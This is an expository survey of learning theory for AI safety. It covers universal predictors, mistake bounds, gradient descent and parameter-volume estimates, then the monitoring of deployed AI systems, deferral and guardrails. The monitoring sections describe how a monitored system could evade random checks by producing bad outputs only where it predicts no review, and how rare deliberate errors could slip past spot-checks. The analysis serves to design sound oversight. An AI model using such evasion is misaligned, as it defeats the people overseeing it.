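One can train a network to predict as a mixture would, rather than hope that its parameters contain a good prior. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) did this by training networks on the outputs of random programs, since running a universal machine on coin tosses samples sequences from Solomonoff's mixture. With enough of these sequences, a network minimizes its average log loss by giving every symbol the mixture's probability after each history. A network that learns to do this can predict without running any programs.

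Grau-Moya and colleagues used programs written in a language with seven instructions. Since some programs run forever, they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols and gave it 200 memory cells. They also proved that the mixture is still universal if some programs are sampled more often than they would be by coin tosses, as long as every program keeps a positive probability. Such sampling in effect changes the reference machine, and in their language it raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.

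They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. One test used sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, matched it on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed.

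No exact optimum was available for sequences from random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose upper bound on the log loss, based on the length of each program after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The networks made more errors on sequences from longer programs, as the theory predicts. Networks trained only on these sequences also improved on other tasks. The transformers gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the LSTMs transferred best to the context trees.

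These results show that a network can learn to compute a Bayesian mixture over trees, but not that it has learned the universal mixture, which Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that the structure came from the programs that generated the data, and that minimizing log loss doesn't by itself introduce a mixture over programs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that training sequences, even those drawn from Solomonoff's mixture, are compatible with any behavior on sequences the network hasn't seen, so success on new sequences must also depend partly on the architecture or the training method. Both points are reasons not to treat low training loss as a sign of universality.

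The mixture that Ebtekar and colleagues defend uses a machine that can consult existing information, which may include training data or a model's weights, so the mixture also offers a standard for judging pretrained networks. The exact form of their theorem bounds the mixture's regret relative to any rival on any data. The bound is a constant plus the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would improve the mixture's prediction of those data. This can be much smaller than the length of the code. If a rival's program contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, the usual bound allows a regret of a million bits, while this one allows little more than the constant.

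### How close the imitation must be

A trained network only approximates the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* measures the gap by η, the expected extra log loss on sequences drawn from the mixture, and shows that even a tiny η allows large errors on some sources. Its other theorems show when this matters.

For a source of weight w, the network's total squared error is at most about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

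So the total is always finite, but it can be large. If η is 0.001 bits and w is 2⁻³⁰, the bound is about 1.2 million, compared with 21 for the exact mixture. Yet the network's error, averaged over all sources by weight, exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η, or 0.0007. The average stays small because a source with a weight of one in a billion contributes only a billionth of its error to it. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on a rare task.

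The bound for a family of tasks depends on the family's share of the training data, not on how rare it is elsewhere. Suppose sequences from an important but rare family make up 1 per cent of the training data and η is again 0.001. The network's average excess error on that family, compared with a mixture over the family alone, is then at most about 5.8. This supports adding examples of neglected tasks to the training data, but only for tasks that someone has thought to add. The bound is also an average over the family, so an adversary who chooses the worst task in it can still cause a much larger excess error.

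Another remedy is to train the network to minimize the average of the p-th power of each sequence's log loss, with p at least 2, so that rare failures count for more. The term η/w then becomes (η/w)^(1/p), where η is now the gap on the new objective. The bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. With p = 2, a penalty of a million would fall to 1,000, up to constant factors, if the gap stayed the same.

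With finite training data, a network may give zero probability to something absent from that data, which makes the expected η infinite. The paper therefore uses squared error to extend its bounds to this case. The contribution from limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. However, the result covers only test sequences of the training length, and the transformers of Grau-Moya and colleagues failed on longer ones.

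### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the parameters to lower the loss. Bushnaq's theorem doesn't cover this procedure, and learning parity shows how different gradient descent can be from a vote over hypotheses. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so a vote that weights them equally makes at most 100 mistakes. A program can compute this vote quickly by solving linear equations, but gradient descent struggles to find the subset.

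*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* is a debate between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry about what this example implies. Bushnaq had proposed in a talk that training a network crudely approximates Solomonoff's method. Dmitry replies that training prefers the simplest small change to the network's current solution. He argues that a simple rule can be learned only if a path of such improvements leads to it, and that often no such path leads to the most compact solution. Bushnaq agrees and describes his proposal as a deliberately simplified story.

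Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reach a similar conclusion from a different example. When the loss is a quadratic bowl, gradient descent pulls the parameters towards the minimum exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones. The results of many training runs are therefore not distributed as Bayes' rule requires. Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent, does eventually reach the right distribution, but it would take unrealistically long. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more plausible, that training ends up in a region of good parameters with probability proportional to the region's volume. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish how many mistakes the network makes during training.

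One can measure those mistakes directly by testing a network on each new batch of data before training on it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies the total log loss from such a run, minus the final network's loss on the same data. It proves that this difference is at least a kind of description length of the final parameters, up to a term that compares the predictions with the true probabilities. A small difference therefore implies a short description, but the result doesn't show that a network with a short description makes few mistakes, which would require an inequality in the opposite direction.

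Deployed networks differ from Bushnaq's learner in another way, because developers usually freeze a network's weights after training. Bushnaq's learner averages over all parameter settings and updates after every label, whereas a frozen network uses one fixed setting. Like a learner that no longer receives labels, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Their weights are also fixed at test time, but they adapt to the sequence as they process it, much as a language model learns from examples in its prompt. This adaptation can follow a mixture's updates if the correct labels appear in the input and the sequence isn't too long. Once earlier labels drop out of the input, the network loses what it learned from them.

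### Measuring the volume

Even for a true Bayesian learner, calculating the bound requires measuring V. Scherlis and Belrose have come closest to doing this. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random parameters have about a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of behaving like the trained network. This corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, which is more than the roughly 990 million bits needed to list 31 million parameters at 32 bits each.

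The figure is so high partly because the method underestimates volume. It picks random directions from the trained network, measures how far one can go in each before the behavior changes too much, and raises these distances to the power of the number of parameters. Almost all the volume lies in rare directions in which one can go very far, and random samples miss them. For example, if a region with a million dimensions has a radius of 10 along half its axes and 1 along the others, the radius in a typical random direction is about 1.4, while the correct average for computing the volume is 3.2. The estimate is then too small by a factor with more than 350,000 digits. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often from flat directions, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

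There is also an error in the other direction. Their definition of similar behavior allows an average difference of 0.01 nats on 20 text sequences, while Bushnaq's bound requires agreement on every input. The region that meets the stricter condition must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Because the two errors have opposite effects, 1.2 billion bits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the quantity in the bound.

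Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. The estimated volume shrank as Pythia learned, and it was smaller for an image classifier that Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained to generalize badly than for a normal one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also shows that the standard estimate is too low, but argues that the estimate is still useful when volumes differ by more than the error.

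Later work makes narrower measurements. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) calls mapping the whole neighborhood of a trained network generally impractical, and instead estimates how many good settings lie at a fixed distance from the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates how fast the volume shrinks within an eight-dimensional slice. This estimate depends on how tightly the method keeps its samples near the starting point. If it keeps them too close, it detects no volume in any direction.

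## Monitoring a deployed system when feedback is scarce

A monitor judges the outputs or actions of another system while that system runs. In the prediction game, each input is one output of the monitored system, together with the request that led to it, and the label is whether the output is acceptable. The monitored system and its users choose the inputs, and some of them may be trying to get bad outputs past the monitor. The basic bound still applies, so a weighted vote makes at most K mistakes, where K is the complexity of the true rule for acceptability. The proof assumes nothing about the system's motives or inner workings.

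The labels have to come from human reviewers or from a slower automated check that people trust more. The "true rule" is the rule those labels follow. If reviewers consistently approve code with a certain hidden flaw, a monitor that also approves it is not counted as making a mistake. A mistake can be a miss, where the monitor passes a bad output, or a false alarm, where it flags a good one. The bound limits only their total, so all K mistakes could be misses.

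None of the work discussed below gives such a bound for a deployed monitor. One obstacle is that nobody knows K for a realistic standard of acceptability. A written policy may fill only a few pages, but a program that applies it must also interpret the policy's language and the outputs. If a classifier in a 1-gigabyte file always gave the right verdict, K would be at most about 8 billion bits, a limit too large to be useful. The other obstacle is that the game supplies a label after every prediction, while the operator of a busy system can review only a small share of its outputs.

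### Random checks

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, considers what guarantees remain when a learning system gets little feedback. Like the frozen networks discussed earlier, a system that developers train for a month and then release unchanged has no mistake bound without strong assumptions about its training data. The system has to keep receiving feedback and learning from it after release.

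The feedback doesn't have to cover every decision. If reviewers check a random 1 per cent of decisions, the learner makes an average of 100 bad decisions for each one that reviewers mark as bad. A bound of ten mistakes therefore corresponds to about 1,000 bad decisions.

The same argument works for any share p of checked decisions. If the vote updates its weights only after a check, it makes at most K mistakes on checked decisions. Reviewers check each mistake with probability p, so the expected total number of mistakes is at most K/p. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it is a million for a rule of 10,000 bits when reviewers check 1 per cent of decisions. The argument fails if the monitored system can predict which outputs reviewers will check. It can then produce bad outputs only in the other rounds, and the vote never updates on them.

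### An error that checks seldom reach

Some questions are too hard for a reviewer to check directly. Christiano gives the example of asking a learner whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the reviewer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. The process then picks one half at random, checks it the same way, and continues until it reaches a claim about a single number, which a person can verify.

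If the learner never gives an answer that would fail a check, all its answers are right. But suppose it believes that 1 is prime and makes no other error. There are 1,007 primes from 1 to 8,000, an odd number, but the learner counts 1,008 and answers "even". It also answers wrongly for the ranges from 1 to 4,000, from 1 to 2,000 and so on, so its answers are all consistent with one another. Only the final check on the number 1 can expose the error, and a random path ends there with probability 1/8,000. On average, the learner therefore answers the original question wrongly 8,000 times before it fails a check, and these wrong answers count as only one mistake in the mistake bound.

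A monitor has the same problem if its verdict on a large piece of work rests on thousands of smaller judgments and reviewers spot-check one of them. Christiano concludes that checks should go to the points most likely to be surprising. More generally, Christiano prefers designs that can survive a few errors at the worst possible moments, because nobody knows how to rule such errors out. (A hypothesis that predicts well until a chosen moment could cause them deliberately.)

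### Verdicts without corrections

A reviewer might report only whether the monitor's verdict was right. This limited feedback causes no extra mistakes when there are two labels, but with k labels, such as different types of harm, it can multiply the number of mistakes by up to roughly k ln k.

Exceptions also raise the mistake bound more under this weaker feedback. Suppose the true rule differs from some rule in the class on at most η inputs. Geneson and colleagues prove that each of these exceptions adds at most a constant times k to the bound when the feedback is only right or wrong, and at most a constant times ln k when the reviewer supplies the correct label.

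Feedback on whole batches is weaker still. Geneson and colleagues give the example of an intruder who must guess several passcodes to log in to an account and learns only whether all of them were right. For batches of r predictions, the factor can be as large as roughly kʳ ln k, and some classes come close to this. With ten labels, kʳ ln k is about 23 for single predictions and about 2,300 for batches of three. A reviewer who reports only that something in a log was wrong therefore helps the monitor far less than one who identifies the entry.

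### Several acceptable answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a version of the game in which an input can have more than one acceptable label. Each hypothesis gives a set of allowed labels for every input, and the learner also predicts a set. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and contains no label that the true hypothesis forbids. For example, physics limits where a moving car can be a second from now, but the driver chooses among the possible positions. A learner that predicts too few positions may miss the one the driver chooses. Including impossible positions is also a mistake, but the feedback doesn't reveal it, because the learner sees only where the car went.

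Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds always stays below a constant, grows like √N, or equals N. The ordinary game has no √N case. With a finite class of n hypotheses, the learner may have to make n − 1 mistakes, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most log₂n in the ordinary game.

In a related game called "apple tasting", the learner sees the true label after only one of its two possible predictions. A monitor is in this position if people review only the outputs it flags. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into one with sets of labels and the same optimal mistake bound.

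For example, suppose that exactly one of n possible outputs is bad. With full feedback, the monitor needs to make only one mistake, as with the single-point rules earlier. If reviewers look only at flagged outputs, an adversary can present each output n times. Whenever the monitor flags a new one, the reviewer calls it acceptable, unless it is the only candidate left. Either the monitor raises n − 1 false alarms, or some output it never flagged could be the bad one, in which case it missed that output n times. With 1,000 possible outputs, the adversary can thus force at least 999 mistakes in a million rounds. With infinitely many possible outputs, the adversary can make the number of mistakes over N rounds grow at least as fast as √N.

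Random checks achieve roughly this rate. Suppose the monitor sends a random share p of N outputs for review, and each unnecessary review counts as a mistake. The expected number of mistakes is at most pN + K/p. This bound is smallest when p is √(K/N), which makes it 2√(KN). If K is 10 and N is a million, the monitor should send about 0.3 per cent of outputs for review, and the expected number of mistakes is at most about 6,300. Christiano's figure doesn't grow with N because it doesn't count the checks.

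### Learning from valid examples only

Sometimes the only feedback is a stream of good examples. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) study a generator that must produce a new item in each round, where an invalid item counts as a mistake. The generator then receives one valid item, but is never told whether its own was valid. They call a set of valid items a "language", though it could equally be a set of acceptable responses.

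The generator gives each candidate language a weight. In each round, it:

1. outputs the item for which the languages that contain it have the largest total weight, leaving out items it has already seen as examples;
2. sees a valid item and deletes every language that doesn't contain it;
3. doubles the weight of each remaining language that doesn't contain the generator's own item.

Every invalid output doubles the weight of the true language, even though the generator receives no feedback that the output was invalid. This is why the doubling rule favors the languages under which the generator has just made a mistake, although doing so seems backwards.

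The total weight, meanwhile, never rises. Let A be the weight of the languages that contain the valid example but not the generator's item, and B the weight of those that contain the generator's item but not the example. Doubling adds A, and deletion removes at least B. A can't be larger than B, because the generator would then have preferred the example to its own item. If the true language starts with weight w and all languages together start with W, then after E invalid outputs w · 2ᴱ ≤ W, and therefore

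E ≤ log₂(W/w).

For an infinite list, the generator starts with a few languages and gradually adds more. It may err in every round before it adds the true language, so the bound increases by the number of those rounds. Kleinberg and colleagues give language i the weight 1/i² and double the number of languages in each round. The bound is then 3 log₂i + 0.72, or at most 60 invalid outputs if the true language is the millionth on the list.

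The method tolerates some invalid examples if it reduces the weight of a language that doesn't contain an example, rather than deleting the language. With n languages and m invalid examples, one version makes at most 2(m + log₂n) mistakes, which is 60 for 1,024 languages and 20 invalid examples.

These bounds apply to a system that generates outputs and don't directly apply to a monitor. Suppose there are two possible rules, "everything is acceptable" and "everything except X is acceptable". A generator can avoid mistakes by never producing X, but a monitor has to judge whatever it receives. If it receives X in every round, it can't learn which rule is true from valid examples other than X, so under one of the two rules it is wrong at least half the time.

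A small limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't guarantee that they happen early. If two languages share a million items and the adversary shows those first, the generator can avoid mistakes by choosing shared items too, but it has to commit to one language in round 1,000,001. It makes at most one mistake, but nobody can rule that mistake out until then.

For a finite collection of languages, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm achieves both the logarithmic bound and the best possible guarantee on the time of the last mistake. For infinite lists, they prove that a generator sometimes has to choose between the two. Earlier work guaranteed that the last mistake on language i comes by about round i or round m, whichever is later, where m is the size of the largest finite overlap between language i and any group of languages before it on the list. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list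 on which every generator with a guarantee of this order makes at least i − 1 mistakes on language i. For the millionth language, that is at least 999,999 mistakes, compared with 60 under the logarithmic bound.

In the proof, the adversary goes through the list and uses up all the items that each language shares with later ones. Each time, the generator must stay with the current language or move on. If it moves on, the adversary can make the current language the true one, and the mistake comes too late for the time guarantee. If the generator always stays and the true language is further down the list, it makes a mistake each time.

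### Feedback on reasoning steps

Richer feedback can help when a verdict depends on a long chain of reasoning. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, model such a chain with a fixed rule that takes a text and adds one token, the small unit of text that language models produce. The rule is applied M times, starting from a prompt, and the last token is the answer. The learner predicts the answer, then sees either the correct answer alone or all M tokens.

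Let d be the Littlestone dimension of the class of next-token rules. If the learner sees every token in the chain as feedback, it makes at most d mistakes, however long the chain length M is. To achieve this, it takes each possible chain of M tokens and computes the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules that fit all earlier feedback and would produce that chain. It then predicts the answer at the end of the chain whose rules have the highest dimension.

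The proof works as it does for the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Two different chains share their text up to the first token where they differ, and given that text as input, the two groups of rules produce different next tokens. The two groups therefore can't both keep the full dimension d, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1.

If the learner sees only final answers, the mistake bound can grow with the chain length M, but at most in proportion to log M. When d is 1, the counting argument in Doron-Arad and colleagues gives a bound of 13 mistakes for chains of 1,000 tokens and 24 for chains of a million, compared with 1 if the learner sees every step. They also show that almost any growth rate between constant and logarithmic occurs for some class.

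Seeing the steps can also greatly reduce the computation needed for learning. In one example, each rule compares a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. The best learner makes on the order of d² mistakes with either kind of feedback. A learner that sees the steps can keep both its running time and its number of mistakes polynomial, but under a standard assumption about the hardness of learning certain circuits, no learner that sees only the answers can.

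These bounds assume that the rule always produces the same next token for the same text. Language models usually choose tokens at random, and Doron-Arad and colleagues show that this can make learning from final answers exponentially harder. They construct a class of two random generators for which predicting the next token incurs constant regret, but predicting the answer after M steps incurs regret on the order of 2ᴹ over about 4ᴹ rounds.

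For a monitor, the steps must also come from the process that determines the correct verdict. A reviewer who follows a fixed procedure and records each step could supply them. The monitored system's own reasoning may not provide these steps, because it may explain how the system chose an output without showing whether the output is acceptable.

### Can anyone calculate the bound?

Developers might want to know in advance how many mistakes to expect. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that nobody can efficiently calculate or even approximate a bound on this number for a language model's safe responses. They see this as an advantage because attackers can't calculate the bound either.

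Spelda and Stritecky treat each safe response as a rule that labels a token 1 if the response contains it. The language model is the learner, deciding whether each candidate token belongs in the response. The best possible mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. They rely on a theorem from *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017). It shows that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm given a complete table of rules and inputs can always compute this dimension to within a certain constant factor. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) strengthens this result under further assumptions. For a table of size n, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows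 more slowly than log n.

An upper bound, however, is easy to find, because the dimension is never more than log₂ of the number of rules. A developer with a table of a million safe responses can count them and conclude that the best learner makes at most 19 mistakes. The hardness results mean that no fast method can always tell whether the true number is near 19 or near 1. Manurangsi points out that an algorithm that always outputs 1 approximates the dimension to within a factor of log n. If the rules are too numerous to list but each has a self-delimiting program of at most k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ of them, so the dimension is at most k.

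The theorem also concerns the worst case. It shows that the dimension is hard to work out for some tables, but it is easy for others, such as the threshold rules described earlier. Spelda and Stritecky apply the theorem by assuming that the safe responses come from the construction in Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof, but they give no evidence that real models' responses have this structure. Even the exact dimension wouldn't predict a given model's behavior, because it describes the best possible learner in the worst case.

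Spelda and Stritecky also asked language models what the hardness of the Littlestone dimension implies. Their safe answer was a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper saying that no efficient learner can commit to a concrete mistake bound. Models that received the paper with the question began their answers with this sentence, as predicted. In another test, the prompt included a hint that such a learner exists. The model correctly replied that one can commit to a bound without knowing the dimension, but Spelda and Stritecky counted this as a failure of alignment. The halving algorithm commits to a bound of log₂ of the number of rules, and it only needs to look through the table in each round. The sentence from the paper is true only of the best possible bound.

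The tests also used the length of the safe answer, 13 tokens, as the mistake bound. A mistake tree of that depth needs at least 2¹³ (8,192) different safe responses, but the experiment specified only one. The tests therefore provide little evidence about mistake bounds.

The protection against attackers is also weak, because an attacker who wants one harmful response doesn't need the sequence of questions that forces the most mistakes. Manurangsi and Rubinstein infer that an adversary can't always find that sequence efficiently. They also note that the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient learner that plays optimally without computing its own bound.

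Computation does limit monitors more directly, because a monitor has to keep up with the system it watches. Geneson and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes only if it is allowed at least as many arithmetic operations per round as the hardest rule in its class requires. For a finite class, that many operations are also enough, although their model doesn't count the work of choosing a new method between rounds.

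### A learned monitor in practice

Engineers who build monitors for physical systems usually aim for a different guarantee. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of an accident within a fixed number of steps. In the paper's main example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway while vehicles cross it. The monitor receives only noisy camera readings of the vehicles' positions, and raises an alarm if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

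The monitor learns a model of how the system moves between hidden states, such as the true positions of the plane and the vehicles. For each possible move, it keeps an interval of probabilities instead of a single estimate, and the interval narrows with more simulated runs. In use, the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the intervals and the readings so far. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, its estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities but has the same noisy readings. The training procedure also searches for sequences whose risk is still uncertain and runs more simulations around them. This is one way to follow Christiano's advice to direct checks to the most informative points.

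Skurka and colleagues tested the monitor on simulations of the airport, of two robots that must avoid each other, and of the board game snakes and ladders. They measured how often it missed danger or raised false alarms, typically on 500 test sequences. It missed danger less often than the ideal monitor, without many extra false alarms, in every benchmark they compared except a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the relevant variables. Two methods that learn directly from data without a model of the system were much less accurate. In one robot test, a monitor that used single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half the sequences, while the interval version almost never did.

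The monitor is guaranteed to approach the ideal one as the number of simulated runs goes to infinity, provided its model has the right states. This guarantee doesn't limit the number of misses for any finite number of runs, and even the ideal monitor can miss an accident because its readings are noisy. The guarantee also assumes a system with fixed probabilities, so it doesn't cover an opponent who studies the monitor and changes tactics. However, the monitor doesn't need anyone to label its verdicts after training. On the larger airport models, every method's estimates were far from the ideal ones, and training on the largest model didn't finish within 12 hours.

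## Deferring when plausible hypotheses disagree

Random checks reveal a mistake only after the learner has made it. If a single mistake can do lasting harm, the learner has to ask a trusted source before making it. A natural rule is to go ahead when every plausible hypothesis gives the same label and defer to the source when they disagree, because then at least one hypothesis is wrong and the learner may be about to follow it.

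### Learners that may never err

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that can answer "I don't know" and then see the true label. A single wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure. The adversary still picks the inputs, and the true rule is in the hypothesis class. The goal is now to bound the number of "I don't know" answers.

For a finite class, the simplest method keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and predicts only when these rules all agree. Otherwise it asks for the label, which eliminates at least one rule because the rules disagree. With N rules, it asks at most N − 1 times, while the halving algorithm makes at most log₂N mistakes.

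Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With three patrons A, B and C, there are six possibilities. In the table, BA means that B starts fights and A prevents them, which is true in this example.

| Patrons present | Surviving pairs that predict a fight | Surviving pairs that predict no fight | What happens |
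|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | AC, BC | AB, BA, CA, CB | No fight |
| A | AB | BA, CA, CB | No fight |
| B and C | BA, CA | CB | Fight |
| B | BA | CA | Fight |

The surviving pairs disagree every time, so a learner that must never err makes four requests. The halving algorithm errs at most once, on the tie in the last row. With ten patrons there are 90 pairs, so the first learner makes at most 89 requests and the halving algorithm makes at most 6 mistakes.

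The gap is this wide for some classes. With 1,024 of the earlier single-point rules, which each label one input 1, a learner needs to make only one mistake. A learner that is not allowed to err has to request the label of each new input until a 1 appears or only one candidate is left, which can take 1,023 requests. Li and colleagues also mention rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. With n possible conditions, a learner needs to make at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that is not allowed to err can need on the order of 2^(n/2) requests, or about a million for n = 40.

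Prior weights don't help when the learner needs unanimity, because a bizarre rule with a weight of one in a trillion can block a prediction as easily as the simplest rule can. On an infinite list of single-point rules, the learner may never stop making requests.

Some infinite classes can still be learned from a few requests. For example, if each label is the distance from a chosen place on a map to an unknown point, three requests are enough to find the point. The first answer places it on a circle, the second leaves at most two candidates, and the third identifies it, provided the three places are not in a line. Noise increases the number of requests needed. The method that Li and colleagues describe requires 738 tosses to learn a coin's bias to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

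### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of requests. For each input, the learner counts the surviving rules on the minority side. If there are fewer than √N, it predicts the majority's label, and otherwise it asks. Each request removes at least √N rules, so the learner makes at most √N requests before the mistake. After the mistake, fewer than √N rules remain, and the learner then asks whenever they disagree, for a total of at most 2√N requests.

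If k mistakes are allowed, the same idea gives at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) requests. The table shows these upper bounds for a class of about a million rules (2²⁰).

| Mistakes allowed | Most requests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up, but someone with two can skip floors until the first egg breaks, and needs about √(2N) drops for N floors. Adjusting the threshold in the same way lowers the upper bound for one mistake from 2,048 requests to about 1,448.

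A similar rule works with prior weights, even on an infinite list. Let the learner ask whenever the lighter side of the vote holds at least a share θ of the surviving weight, and follow the heavier side otherwise. A mistake then leaves less than a share θ of the weight, and a request removes at least a share θ. The true rule always survives, so E mistakes and R requests satisfy

E · log₂(1/θ) + R · log₂(1/(1 − θ)) ≤ log₂(1/w(h)).

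For a 20-bit rule and θ = 1/32, the learner makes at most 3 mistakes and 436 requests. With θ = 1/1,024, it makes at most 1 mistake but up to 14,188 requests. If θ is no larger than w(h), the learner makes no mistakes, because the hypotheses that agree with the true rule always hold at least a share w(h) of the weight. But to choose such a θ, the designer has to know how complex the true rule might be.

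### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

If the answers are partly random, a single answer usually can't refute a hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem on averaging the top few hypotheses came up earlier, designed an imitation learner for this case. A demonstrator, such as a human expert, knows how to act in a world that never resets. In each step the imitator either acts or asks the demonstrator to act, and it learns about the demonstrator only from the steps in which it asks. It starts with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. In each step, it:

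1. ranks the models by current weight, and keeps those that have at least α times the combined weight of themselves and all heavier models;
2. finds, for each action, the lowest probability that any model in this top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability;
3. asks the demonstrator with the probability left over.

Suppose the top set contains two models. One assigns probability 90 per cent to the demonstrator turning left and 10 per cent to turning right, and the other assigns 60 and 40 per cent. The imitator turns left with probability 60 per cent, turns right with 10 per cent, and asks with 30 per cent. If both models assigned the same probabilities, it would never ask, even if the demonstrator's choice were random under both.

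Let w be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also limited false alarms in the earlier tests with imaginary bets. The reciprocal of the true model's current weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

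As long as the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action is at most the true one. The imitator is therefore never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action on its own, and it never takes one that the demonstrator would never take. If the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability q, the demonstrator's own choices also contribute, so an action's total probability is at most (1 + q) times its probability under the demonstrator.

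This would be trivial if the imitator always asked. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

S = A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so q tends to zero. The number of requests can still grow without limit, but it follows from the bound that the expected number in T steps is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3), a shrinking share of all steps.

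The last of their theorems concerns whole courses of events. It assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Suppose some bad event has probability p within t steps when the demonstrator always acts. With the imitator in charge, the probability that this event happens while the true model stays in the top set is at most about

t²S / (ln(t²S/(27p)))³,

leaving out a smaller term in the denominator. The bound approaches zero as p does, so sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely. It doesn't require a limit on how bad the event is.

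### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models of the employee. A client quits if the restaurants chosen so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

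With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the employee an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit. A client needs a restaurant in only three eighths of the steps, and in the others all the models agree that there is nothing to do, so the imitator queried the employee on roughly 4 per cent of the real decisions. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the models in the top set gave one choice for the second client probabilities from 11 to 44 per cent. The true probability was 22 per cent, and the imitator used 11 per cent.

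The theorem about the top set is strong here, since α/w is only about one in 190 million, but the other two guarantee almost nothing. The bound on the sum of q³, S, is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum can't exceed the number of steps anyway. The bound on bad events falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the employee has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The run did far better than the theorems guarantee, but the problem had only three clients and the class contained the true model.

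The bounds are large because α has to be smaller than w, which makes S grow at least like the fourth power of 1/w. If w is 1/1,024, α is a hundredth of that, and there are two actions, S is about 5 × 10¹⁹. A weighted vote with the same w makes at most 10 mistakes. Cohen and colleagues call S's dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They also can't say in general how to estimate w, which the designer needs to choose α.

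### Blocking actions that might be harmful

An agent can choose its own actions instead of copying a demonstrator, while a guardrail blocks dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how such a guardrail can bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true.

A weighted average of the predictions isn't a safe bound. Suppose three hypotheses have 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the weight, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.1, 2 and 80 per cent respectively. The average is about 1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the action. But if the third hypothesis is true, the action has an 80 per cent chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues instead use the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible, and their theorems specify what counts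 as plausible.

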